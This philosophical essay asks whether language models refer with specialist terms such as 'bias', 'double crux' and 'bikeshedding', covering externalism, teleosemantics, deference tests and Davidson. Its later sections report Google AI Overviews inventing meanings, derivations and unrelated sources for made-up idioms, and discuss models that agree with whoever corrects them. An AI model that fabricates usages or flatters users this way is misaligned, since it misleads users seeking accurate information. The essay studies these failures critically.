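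Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a model may separate two patterns of use without either pattern being about animals. That is a fair point, but by their own account, an implicit intention depends on which internal state explains what the speaker says. A model with different states for the two senses, which steer what it writes next, seems to have part of what they ask for. It would still lack a connection between one of those states and actual bats. The argument that the network could just as well be processing proteins doesn't show that this connection is missing. People see and hear even though their nerve cells carry the same sort of electrical pulse whether the signal began in the eye or the ear.

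In their last argument about processing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers had produced text with exactly the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English and write the same answers. They use this example against Lederman and Mahowald, who think that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible, and it seems to succeed, since the model would be responding only to patterns. But someone who holds that words inherit their reference can accept the example, just as they can accept the model that learned from ant trails.

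### The aardvark called Napoleon

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a speaker can use a word to refer to something without knowing what makes the word refer to it, but they disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about what borrowing a word involves. They attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen a position they call *weak deference*, on which a word has its conventional meaning whenever its user picked it up by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning.

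Kripke's aardvark example is a counterexample to weak deference as it stands. Someone hears people talk about Napoleon and names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". The owner got the name from a community that uses it for the emperor, but now uses it to refer to the aardvark. Contact with the community is therefore not enough to preserve the name's reference. Kripke also required an intention to use the name as its source did, which the owner lacks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that without this *deferential intention*, a word gets either a new reference or none.

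The example doesn't quite establish that, because the aardvark's owner also differs from an ordinary borrower in having decided to use the name for something else. Perhaps that decision breaks the chain. Koch argues for a position of this sort. People say "Obama" automatically, without intending each time to conform to anyone's usage, so later uses require only that they not decide to deviate. Koch grants that when a borrower first acquires the name, something must connect their use to earlier use. In people this is an intention, but Koch thinks a model's design provides the connection instead, because engineers build models to continue the uses of words in the training text.

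Koch defends this in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* by appealing to the purpose of Kripke's condition, which is to exclude speakers who abandon an existing practice. People need an intention to stay in the practice because they are free to leave it. A model isn't, since it cannot decide to give the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, as the speaker in Kripke's example does. Green had objected that models process words quite differently from people. Koch replies that a model has to continue the same practice but doesn't have to use the same mechanism.

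The philosopher Samuel Wheeler objects in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that training does not pass on any practice. He argues that texts supply a model with facts about sequences of words, much as Kant's books would supply data to someone counting how often philosophers write "and". What Kant meant would make no difference to the count. The comparison is a little unfair, because a count keeps only a number, while training produces a system that puts "Kant" into the same sorts of sentences as people do. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence. Still, Koch needs to explain why reproducing a pattern of use amounts to continuing the practice that produced it, and the builders' aim of imitating human language may not be enough.

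Mandelkern and Linzen keep the requirement of an intention but weaken it. They distinguish a *thick* intention, to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, from a *thin* one, to refer to whatever the word's history in one's community has made it refer to. Luke's false message about Peano rules out the thick version. The thin version can't require explicit thoughts about speech communities, since few people ever have them. It requires only an implicit sense of oneself as a member of a community and a disposition to speak as it does. Children have both, unlike ants. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, because intending might require consciousness, goals of one's own or an ability to represent other minds. But they say nobody should hold models to a higher standard than children.

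Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a thin, general intention can at most settle which language someone is speaking. It doesn't settle which "bat" Sita means, so she also needs a specific intention. This is their most important point for specialist terms, because a speaker who wants to talk as others do still has to follow some particular group's usage.

### Statistical bias and legal bias

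The word "bias" has one technical sense in statistics and another in law, and both can come up in a single dispute about pay. In statistics, the bias of a method is the difference between its average result over repeated samples and the true value. Suppose a statistician estimates how widely pay varies in a large company by taking a random sample of ten salaries and averaging their squared distances from the sample's own mean. On average, this method gives nine-tenths of the true variance, so she reports a downward bias of one-tenth. This bias has nothing to do with her motives, and statisticians sometimes prefer a biased method because its results vary less from sample to sample. In law, a judge, juror or witness is biased if they lean towards one side, and showing this can get a judge removed or a witness discredited.

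Suppose a chatbot writes, "The expert's estimate shows bias." Statisticians and lawyers use "bias" differently, but both speak English, so an intention to use the word as English speakers do would not settle what the sentence means. An intention to defer to the experts would not settle it either, since there are two groups of experts. Koch's appeal to design has the same problem. Engineers built the model to continue both groups' practices, and the absence of any wish to deviate from either doesn't determine which practice fixes the word's meaning here.

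Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection about personal names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a model starts from the same encoding of the name for all of them. Suppose a famous boxer were the main source of the information under that name in the training text. Cappelen and Dever's dominant-source principle would then imply that a model telling another Muhammad his credit score was talking about the boxer.

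Wheeler describes a case that suggests how software can avoid this. He and his son are both called Samuel, share an email account and use the same bank. The bank sends a message to "SAMUEL" about shopping for a car. The name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the bank's computer took it from that man's customer form. Wheeler attributes this reference to the shared intentions of the bank and its customers, and thinks that ChatGPT's ordinary uses of names have no such link to a particular person. But when a chatbot takes a name from a file a user has given it, the link looks much like the one in the bank's message.

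Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for an exception. They say that a model's use of "tall" has no determinate meaning as long as it isn't "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". They mention this only in passing, but it could cover a large share of questions about jargon, because people who ask about a term usually supply it, often with the document where they found it. Someone has then already used the word with an intention, and the model's answer may be able to take the word's meaning from that use.

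Suppose the company's lawyer gives a chatbot the statistician's report and asks about the bias it mentions. The chatbot answers, "The report admits a bias, so the other side could argue that its author favours the company." The report does admit a bias in the statistical sense, but the conclusion follows only if "bias" has its legal sense. The answer therefore contains a fallacy if the chatbot's word has the sense it had in the report. If nothing gives the word a sense, there is no fallacy, and only a lawyer who acts on the answer makes a mistake. The first description is more natural, though that doesn't prove it correct. Both fields took the word from ordinary English, where it means a slant, so this confusion is harder to notice than one between a bat that flies and a bat used in cricket.

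### Selecting a word without intending to

Context alone could determine which sense a word has. "Bias" would have its statistical sense near "sample" and "variance", as Mandelkern and Linzen suggested for "kiwi". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that context helps listeners work out what a speaker intended but does not replace the intention. They can cite Sita, who meant the animal although her surroundings suggested the sports equipment.

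Stone and Stojnić explain such cases differently, using an account of how people produce speech. Before someone says a word, an automatic process selects it from the person's mental store of words, and sometimes the process selects the wrong one. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant did not intend to say "rats" or to mean rats, but the word still has its usual meaning, so the answer is wrong and the contestant loses the point. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word's meaning depends on which word the process selected and on that word's history, not on what the speaker intended.

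This also explains Sita's case. Her mind selected the animal word, so her sentence was false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge. Her intention and the selected word agree, so the example cannot show which of them determines the meaning. In the quiz, the contestant's intention and the selected word differ, and the word determines the meaning. That is good evidence that meaning doesn't require a specific intention, but the contestant still intends to speak English, so it doesn't show that meaning requires no intention at all. To argue that the general intention isn't required either, Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program's moves count as chess moves because it calculates in accordance with the rules, even though it has no intention of following them.

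They treat the aardvark the same way. Its owner has coined a new word spelled like the emperor's name. This is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot mean that the emperor lost and the aardvark is dirty. If they are right, the example doesn't show that an intention keeps a word's meaning constant, because the owner is using a different word.

On this account, what "bias" means in a chatbot's answer depends on which sense the model selected while producing it. Researchers could in principle investigate this by examining the model's internal states. In the answer about the report, the model may have selected the statistical sense and then continued as if it had selected the legal one. Or its internal state may have fallen somewhere between the two, in which case the sceptics could be right that nothing determines the meaning of that one word.

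This account is stricter than the inheritance view in one way, because a model can only select a term that it has. Stone and Stojnić note that someone who knows only the sports word might take "cut the racket" as an instruction to take equipment apart. To understand it, the listener has to infer that it is an unfamiliar expression. "Double crux" poses the same problem. If a model treats the phrase in a user's message as a new term, it can add to the chain that leads back to CFAR. If it simply combines "double" with "crux", its phrase seems to mean only what the two words mean together, even though the user was asking about CFAR's technique.

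### Learning from text without a meaning of its own

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer concerns. The reader assumes it is the animal, because otherwise the sentence would be obviously false and wouldn't answer the question, and so ends up with a true belief about bats. The reader is in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning*, and say a reader could equally well give it to a sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand.

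This works well for "bat" because the reader knows both senses and plenty of facts about each. A lawyer who knows only the legal sense of "bias" will read the chatbot's answer in that sense, and nothing in it will look obviously false. Someone new to double crux can only fall back on the surface reading. So the readers who most need a specialist term explained are the least able to supply the right ersatz meaning.

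The sceptics therefore still need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and they can use their own description of a model's "hallucinations" as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. For a specialist term, the interpretation that matters is the one a competent member of the relevant community would give. The lawyer can ask the statistician whether the chatbot's account of her report is true when read in her own sense, without either of them first deciding whether the chatbot meant anything. The lawyer has some reason to ask. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, if chatbots assert nothing, their answers are not testimony, and it is unclear what entitles anyone to rely on them.

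## The view that a model's function decides whether it can share expert concepts

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that what a machine's words can be about depends on what the machine is for. On this view, a chatbot that advises patients might share the doctors' concept of arthritis, while a program that only predicts the next word could not, even if both wrote the same sentences. The chatbot would need a function that concerns patients and their illnesses, and a disposition to change how it uses a word when experts correct it, but not the deferential intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

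### Rashes and the word "rash"

Butlin relies on *teleosemantics*, the theory that a state inside an animal or a machine represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the standard example. When a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, it has mistaken the dirt for a fly. This counts as a mistake only because the frog's eyes, brain and tongue evolved to catch flies.

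Butlin's example is an imaginary medical triage chatbot that works out from a typed conversation what is probably wrong with a user and recommends what to do. It would most likely do this by building up a record of the user's condition, for instance that the user has a red patch of skin on the calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is accurate, the advice will tend to be good. Butlin concludes that the record is about skin and the tropics, not the words "skin" and "tropics", although the chatbot has never encountered skin or the tropics themselves.

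GPT-3, the OpenAI model Butlin compares it with, had learned only to continue texts, which required information about which words tend to follow which. It also answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly without supporting text. Butlin doesn't think this shows that it represented the world. A model that names Richard I as the king before John may represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences to that effect are common. He prefers the second explanation partly because GPT-3 could be expected to repeat common misconceptions. That reason is weak, since people repeat misconceptions too, and Burge's patient had one about arthritis.

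A clinic could still have used GPT-3 with patients, but Butlin replies that this would give it only an *expedient function*, like that of a screwdriver used to open a tin of paint. What a system represents depends on its *proper function*, the intended performance that guided its makers when they built or modified it.

### Sharing the doctors' concept

Butlin holds that a chatbot has the concept of a rash only if it can both represent rashes and recombine what it represents. For example, if it can represent red skin and a green plant, it must also be able to represent green skin and a red plant. He expects useful chatbots to be able to do this, because patients report symptoms in unusual combinations.

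He then distinguishes three ways in which a chatbot's concept might differ from a doctor's. He uses *content* to mean reference. *Conceptions* vary with how much people know, so an expert on Leibniz has a much richer conception of him than other people do. *Cognitive significance* concerns whether two concepts strike a thinker as obviously about the same thing. Two people might watch a man being interviewed on television without realising that they see him on their train every morning. If one says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other takes this to be about the man on the train, the listener has misunderstood, even though both are thinking of the same man.

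Butlin thinks that shared words usually prevent such misunderstandings, because listeners assume that other people mean the same thing by a word as they do. Words with several senses, such as "bias", are an exception.

People can share a concept even when their conceptions of it differ a great deal. Unlike a lay speaker, a chatbot may have a textbook's worth of information about headaches without ever having had one. Some philosophers hold that certain concepts, such as pain or red, require experience. Butlin points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English. He thinks that even if one concept of red is available only to people who have seen the colour, another is available from books and is enough for understanding "rashes are typically red". The objection is weaker still for much jargon, since a term like "double crux" isn't tied to any particular sensation.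 Practice may matter more, given how much trouble CFAR's instructors had putting the search for a crux into words.

Like Burge's patient, the chatbot gets a concept with the same content as the doctors' through deference. Butlin's clearest criterion for deference is being disposed to adjust one's use of a concept to follow the experts' use. Suppose a chatbot has information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and a user consults it about a rash from a marker pen. If the chatbot calls the pen mark a tattoo and the user corrects it, it should stop applying the word to such marks. The authority in this case is an ordinary English speaker. For technical medical terms, Butlin suggests, the chatbot might itself be an expert, because its builders would maintain a special store of medical knowledge. He expects chatbots to defer because one that used words in its own way would do its job badly.

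He describes two other ways to acquire a concept from someone else. Someone who hears of an architectural genre called "prairie style" immediately has a concept whose content comes from the phrase. Someone who can't recognise a curlew can keep track of curlews through a friend who mentions hearing them, and a chatbot could likewise keep track of headaches through its users' reports.

Millière and Buckner read Butlin's requirement as a weaker one, which a model meets simply by adjusting its use of words to fit the patterns in its training text. The two readings can give different results for a rare term such as "double crux". If most uses of the term in the training text came from people guessing at its meaning, a model would meet the weaker requirement by matching their usage. Butlin's criterion would still require it to defer to CFAR's own account when it encountered that account.

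### What later training adds

Butlin contrasted a text predictor with an imaginary product. Today's chatbots are text predictors that developers have trained further, so they fit both sides of his contrast. Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his position. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from the *ultimate* functions this may serve, such as describing something accurately.

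| Stage | What the model does | Function it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | predicts the next token of existing text | tracking the world, but only in limited domains where this is the efficient way to predict |
| Instruction tuning | learns from examples of good responses to instructions | possibly tracking whatever makes a response successful |
| Preference tuning | learns to give the answers that human judges prefer, for example because they are more accurate | tracking facts, which is the clearest case |
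| Use, with examples in the prompt | picks up a task from the examples | a temporary function, if the task concerns the world |

Their main argument is about preference tuning in which judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then makes such answers more probable. It preserves some of the model's internal states because they help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. A model that makes mistakes can still meet this condition, because a state can have the function of tracking something and fail to track it, as with the frog.

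The evidence about pre-training comes from a small model that learned only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier than a game with fixed rules.

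Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, and this training could give a model a function that concerns a technical term. Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Suppose the task is to write an idempotent payment request, and an automatic test sends it twice and checks that the customer has paid only once. A model that took the word to mean something else would keep failing. Training would therefore favour internal states that track what programmers mean by the word.

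Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaningful states, which many simple organisms have. In a 2026 post about their paper, they add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, which undermines Grindrod's premise that it is marginal.

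*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes a more serious criticism, arguing that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, not towards the world. A judge who has never heard of double crux may well prefer a confident explanation based on the words "double" and "crux" to an admission of ignorance. Training on such preferences would favour states that track which explanations sound right to outsiders. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that a model's states may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts, and these states could be an example.

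The criticism is much weaker if the judges belong to the right community. Programmers' habits determine what "bikeshedding" means, so a model that tracked their beliefs about the word would track most of the facts about its meaning. For specialist terms, then, the strength of the criticism depends largely on whom developers recruit as judges.

Some philosophers would reject this approach. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that teleosemantics owes its credibility to animals without language, whose states evolved to serve functions such as feeding and fleeing, and that it explains little about systems selected for adequate language. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the opposite side, rejecting the objection that models cannot represent the world because nobody trained them to. Cojocariu's point seems strongest for models that learn only from judgements of their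 prose. It seems weaker in the payment example, where success depends on what happens to the customer's money.

### Identical copies

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that it is absurd to hold that chatbots refer to things but predictors do not. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for conversation, but the model is already so good at it that the procedure changes none of its parameters. On this view, the fine-tuned model refers to things and the identical original does not. If people then share copies of both online, there will be many identical models, only some of which understand language.

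An externalist can accept this, since Putnam and his identical duplicate also differ in what they mean by "elm". Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly accept that if a new model's random starting parameters happened to match those of a trained one, the new model's states would represent nothing, though even brief training would begin to change that. But Søgaard's case is more awkward than Putnam's, because Søgaard's copies could advise the same patients in the same hospital, while Putnam's duplicates live among people who use the word differently.

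A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, avoids the problem by basing functions on people's intentions for a system instead of on its training history. A system's *deployment function* is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part gets its function from what it contributes to that job. The part can have this function even if nobody knows how it works. The Romans did not know that certain minerals in their concrete formed structures that resist fractures in seawater, but on this account forming those structures was still the minerals' function. Both of Søgaard's copies would then represent the same things as long as they did the same work, and so would GPT-3 in a clinic, contrary to Butlin.

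On this account, a company can't give a model the concept of double crux just by deploying it to explain double crux. Some part of the model has to contribute to the explanation by carrying information about the technique. The account still faces the objection that Lederman and Mahowald raised about builders' intentions, that the same model would mean different things in two products.

Søgaard also argues that plain language models already meet Butlin's criteria for deference. If the people who wrote the training text count as experts, a model learns during training to stop applying words where those people would not. That is a fair point about training, but Butlin's tattoo example concerns a correction in conversation. A model that only continues text might follow the user's correction with an apology or an argument, depending on which was more likely to come next in the dialogue.

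### Producers and consumers of a name

Grindrod agrees with Butlin's original conclusion about pre-training for a reason close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* argument, namely that a model could learn to predict a language whose expressions referred to nothing. But Grindrod denies that this makes the model's output meaningless. Theories such as Butlin's explain how mental states get their meaning, whereas words belong to a linguistic system that already exists, and using that system may require less than having meaningful mental states does.

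Grindrod develops this idea from Gareth Evans's later work on names. A *naming practice* is a body of information, some of it possibly false, that a community publicly associates with a named thing. *Producers* deal with the thing directly, can recognise it, and add to the information. *Consumers* only draw on the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and consumers use a name in the fullest sense even though they depend on producers. Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers. Their flexible answers show that they have stored the associated information, but they take no part in maintaining the relation between a name and its bearer.

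Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this condition and so needs another way to decide which practice an ambiguous word belongs to. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle this. But in the lawyer's conversation about the statistician's report, a statistical bias was later treated as a legal one, so on this proposal the chatbot might have changed the subject rather than committed a fallacy.

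CFAR's instructors are producers for "double crux" because they run the exercise and revise their account of it, while a model that learned the term from their essays is a consumer. The distinction is less clear for "bikeshedding". Programmers maintain that word by applying it to new arguments, many of which take place in writing. A model that reads a mailing list and correctly identifies a case of bikeshedding has encountered an instance directly, so it seems to be doing part of a producer's work.

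Consumers can also change a practice. Grindrod gives the example of an influential historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, and accepts that models could have a similar effect. *Technohybridism* (2026) objects that the debate about whether models acquire meaning from communities has left open how models' output changes those communities' practices. A chatbot's wrong definition of bikeshedding could become correct if enough newcomers learned the word from it.

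Grindrod's other account comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On this account, speakers and hearers keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both of them, and a use of the word is meaningful if that usefulness helps to explain why it occurred. The usefulness of words doesn't explain the ants' pattern in the sand, and it explains very little about the output of a program that always picks the word most likely to follow the previous one. Grindrod argues that it does help to explain a language model's output, because the model has analysed the many factors that lead people to use a word. But for a term that occurs only a few times in the training text, the model's analysis may be nearly as shallow as the simple program's.

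### Inferential and referential competence

Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between two kinds of competence with words. *Inferential competence* is the ability to connect words with other words, for example by defining, paraphrasing, translating or drawing conclusions. *Referential competence* is the ability to connect words with things, for example by recognising a chair or fetching a hammer on request. Putnam had a little inferential competence with "elm" but no referential competence.

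A model that defers well mainly shows inferential competence. After the correction about the pen mark, the chatbot should no longer infer "there is a tattoo" from "there is ink on the skin". It could learn this without being able to recognise a tattoo in a photograph. Deference is most useful to speakers who, like Putnam, lack referential competence.

Testing whether a model can apply "elm" requires photographs or some other contact with trees, but testing "bikeshedding" requires only text, such as records of several meetings, some with bikeshedding and some with ordinary digressions. Søgaard argues that models have at least a weak form of referential competence, because their word vectors are arranged similarly enough to the representations in image-processing systems that researchers can match the two. This similarity is evidence about a model's vocabulary as a whole, but it provides little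 evidence about a rare term.

### Testing whether a model defers

Butlin's criterion suggests three observable signs of deference: the model accepts correction from the right source, keeps to it for the rest of the conversation, and resists correction from the wrong source. The third is needed because a model that agrees with everyone would also show the first. Burge's patient accepted his doctor's account of arthritis but presumably wouldn't have accepted a different one from a taxi driver.

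Suppose a model has described double crux as a dispute with two decisive points. The tests might then come out as follows.

| Test | A model that defers | A model that agrees with everybody | A model that never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user shows it CFAR's essay | changes its account | changes its account | keeps its account |
| Much later, the user describes a dispute with two decisive points and asks whether it was a double crux | says that this isn't enough | may say yes if the user seems to expect it | says yes |
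| A stranger to the technique says that the phrase means a compromise | keeps CFAR's account | changes its account again | keeps its own account |

The second test uses a new case because a model could repeat CFAR's definition without applying it. A correction may also last only because other software saves it in a file and later inserts it into the model's context. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model, one of its components or the whole system has representational content, and the same question applies to deference. For the user, the whole system's behaviour is what matters.

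Two experiments from November 2026 cover parts of this. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) included questions about contracts that give a word a narrow meaning. A model answered wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly after seeing it. A contract's own definition is clearly the right source for its terms, so this is evidence of the first sign.

But *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that models also accept definitions when they shouldn't. In its translation tasks, models often used the meaning that a prompt supplied for a word even when told to ignore it. When the experimenters changed "means" to "may mean" in every prompt, the rate at which the models used the supplied meaning fell from 75.07% to 57.34%, with drops of 9.33 to 32.70 percentage points for individual models. The rate also depended more on whether the rest of the sentence supported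 that meaning. The drop is encouraging, because someone who defers should take account of how sure a source is, but the models still adopted a merely possible meaning more than half the time.

That change varied how firmly the prompt stated a meaning but not who stated it, so it can't show whether a model would accept an instructor's definition over a stranger's. Millière and Buckner called for more sustained experiments on whether models can interact deferentially with people. In a good experiment, the right source would give a correct but surprising definition, and the wrong source would give the term's surface reading. A model that judged definitions only by how plausible they sounded would then choose the wrong source's definition.

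## The view that meaning can be worked out from context

Choosing the most plausible definition usually works in conversation, though it is a poor way to find out what CFAR's instructors mean by "double crux". People understand words they have never heard, and words the speaker has got wrong, by settling on what the speaker most plausibly meant. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) that understanding speech consists in this skill and doesn't require a shared convention. If he was right, a language model that works out a meaning for an unfamiliar phrase on the spot is doing what any competent listener does.

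### Mrs Malaprop's epitaphs

Davidson took his title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who mixes up words that sound alike. She says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". No dictionary gives "epithet" as a meaning of "epitaph", but her listeners understand her.

To explain how, Davidson distinguishes two "theories" that a listener has about a speaker. He uses the word only to describe what listeners can do, and doesn't think they consciously hold theories. The *prior theory* describes how a listener is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks. The *passing theory* describes how the listener actually interprets her words on that occasion.

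Suppose a man who speaks ordinary English meets Mrs Malaprop for the first time. In his prior theory, "derangement" means disorder and an "epitaph" is an inscription on a tomb. She is talking about her own way of speaking, so a remark about disordered tombstones would be absurd, and he infers that she means something else. Guided by the sound of the words, he forms a passing theory in which "derangement" means arrangement and "epitaph" means epithet. The new meaning applies wherever else she uses the word, so if she adds that a good epitaph is short, he must take her to be praising short epithets.

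Mrs Malaprop also has a prior theory, which is her belief about how her listener is prepared to interpret her, and a passing theory, which is the one she intends him to use. The two are the same because she thinks "epitaph" is the word for an epithet. She and her listener start with different prior theories and end with the same passing theory. Davidson concludes that people need to share only the passing theory, not what they had already learned. They can't have learned the passing theory in advance, since it may apply to a single remark.

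Speakers still can't mean whatever they like, because they need good reason to expect that the audience has enough clues to work out the meaning. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice "There's glory for you" and claims to mean "there's a nice knock-down argument for you". Davidson denies that Humpty Dumpty can mean this, because he knows that Alice has no way of guessing it. When the philosopher Keith Donnellan ended a reply to a critic with the same words, he could mean that he had given a nice knock-down argument, because the critic had just accused him of sharing Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning.

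Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", at least as many philosophers and linguists conceive of one. Lepore and Ludwig, in *The Reality of Language*, argue that this is less drastic than it sounds. They read him as rejecting the idea that a community's conventions fix a vocabulary and a set of rules, and that mastering these is both necessary and sufficient for interpreting its members. Mrs Malaprop's case is good evidence that this mastery isn't sufficient, but weaker evidence that it isn't necessary, because, as Lepore and Ludwig point out, her listener notices the mistake partly by knowing what "epitaph" conventionally means.

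### Learning words from how people use them

Davidson thought that everyone relies on this skill all the time. A listener's prior theory may not include the name of a new baby or visitor, or a friend's new nickname. People learn much of their ordinary vocabulary in a similar way, since most have looked up only a small fraction of the words they know. A new programmer who reads "We spent an hour bikeshedding the colour of the button and never got to the security hole" could guess that bikeshedding means wasting time on something minor. A few more sentences like it would suggest that the minor thing is always one on which anybody can have an opinion. A good example of "double crux" can reveal even more, and this one comes close to giving CFAR's definition: "Ana and Ben tried a double crux on school uniforms, and found that each would switch sides depending on whether uniforms hide class differences."

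Language models are very good at this kind of inference. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that models can make sense of text in which random nonsense strings have replaced most or all of the content words. In one example, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair". The paper credits this to the structural patterns that remain, which makes it hard to dismiss a model's guesses as free association. But the grammar of that sentence fits "He painted a small boat" equally well, so a reader needs other clues to choose between them. A user who types only a term and asks what it means gives the model hardly any of these clues.

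Specialist terms may also give readers no sign that they should look for another meaning. Mrs Malaprop's listener looks for one because the standard meaning is absurd. But "I think we've found a double crux" makes sense if its words are given their ordinary meanings, just as the chatbot's remark about "bias" made sense to the lawyer.

### Explaining sayings that nobody says

In April 2025 many people found that Google would explain almost any made-up phrase if they searched for it followed by the word "meaning". The explanations appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google introduced at the top of its search results in 2024. According to Tangermann's *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice*, the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios noticed this first. In the best-known example, Greg Jenner, a user of the social network Bluesky, searched for the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice".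 The answer called it an idiom meaning that nobody can trick a person a second time after tricking them once.

Many of the guesses were sensible. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the system explained "rope won't pull a dead fish" as meaning that force alone can't achieve something that needs cooperation. Others were strained. For "you can't golf without a fish", the system suggested that a golf ball might count as a fish because of its shape.

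Some answers also included evidence or a history. When the software developer Simon Willison tried "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", the system said that the swan symbolized something small and harmless and the hurricane something overwhelming. It also linked to two pages that had nothing to do with the saying, apparently because they mentioned "black swan" events. For "peanut butter platform heels", it suggested that the phrase referred to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to show how diamonds form under pressure. *Hallucinated proverbs*, by the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2025), quotes a *Wired* report that the feature would confirm that a user's gibberish was a real saying and also explain its derivation.

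Users sometimes asked for these histories. Laptop Mag's *Google's AI Overview is hallucinating again, this time with hilarious fake idioms* advised readers to add "meaning", "explanation" or "backstory" to an invented phrase. Asking for a backstory presupposes that there is one, so the user contributed to the error. Still, a librarian given the same request would check whether the saying existed before explaining its origin.

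The answers could also change from one search to another. Tangermann's article shows "the bicycle eats first" explained once as advice that cyclists eat enough carbohydrates and once as advice that a learner master balance before harder skills. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder meaning". Google cited a source that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but did not mention "milk the thunder", and a later search produced entirely different sources. If the system had been reporting how people use a saying, its answers should have varied less and its sources should have contained the saying.

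Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) printed Google's response. Google said that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and an AI Overview sometimes appears "in an effort to provide helpful context". Google called topics with little relevant content "data voids" and said it had made changes to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them. It also said that AI Overviews show information backed up by top web results, which seems inconsistent with the swan and thunder examples. In Android Authority's test, the results page showed a notice that Google had found no results for the exact phrase.

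It is unclear how much of this behaviour remains. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, October 2026) reports that AI Overviews still often appear when Google can't match a search to any page. For one made-up query that looked like a bad typo, the system replied that it might be a typo or random keyboard input. That is a good reply, but random letters are much easier to recognise as meaningless than a grammatical sentence about a badger.

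AI Overviews seem to have become more accurate in general. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 searches in which accuracy was 85 per cent with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91 per cent with Gemini 3. Google objected that the analysis used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors. The benchmark also consists of factual questions that have answers, so even if the figures are right, they don't necessarily show that AI Overviews explain fewer non-existent sayings. Experiments that measure how often models explain non-existent terms are better evidence on that question.

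### What a speaker means and what a phrase means

Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) partly defends the system. New expressions appear all the time, and people mishear or misremember old ones, so a search engine can't easily tell a new saying from nonsense. The article finds the guesses logical and mainly criticizes how Google presented them, because users couldn't tell whether an answer came from somebody else's explanation or was the system's best guess.

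That seems right about the guesses, but the answers confused interpreting a speaker, which is saying what they probably meant, with reporting a usage, which is saying what a phrase means among some group of people. A report is false if no group uses the phrase that way, even when the guess behind it is sensible. It would have been a good guess about an imaginary speaker to say that someone who used the phrase would probably mean that you can't fool the same person twice. But it was false to say that the idiom means this, because there was no such idiom.

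| Remark | What the speaker means | What the expression means to the people who use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Malaprop: "a nice derangement of epitaphs" | a nice arrangement of epithets | a disorder of tomb inscriptions |
| Someone refusing a second loan to a friend who never repaid the first: "You can't lick a badger twice" | you won't fool me again | nothing, because no group uses it |
| A manager whose meeting has wandered off the subject: "Let's stop bikeshedding" | let's get back to the subject | let's stop arguing over trivia that everyone understands |

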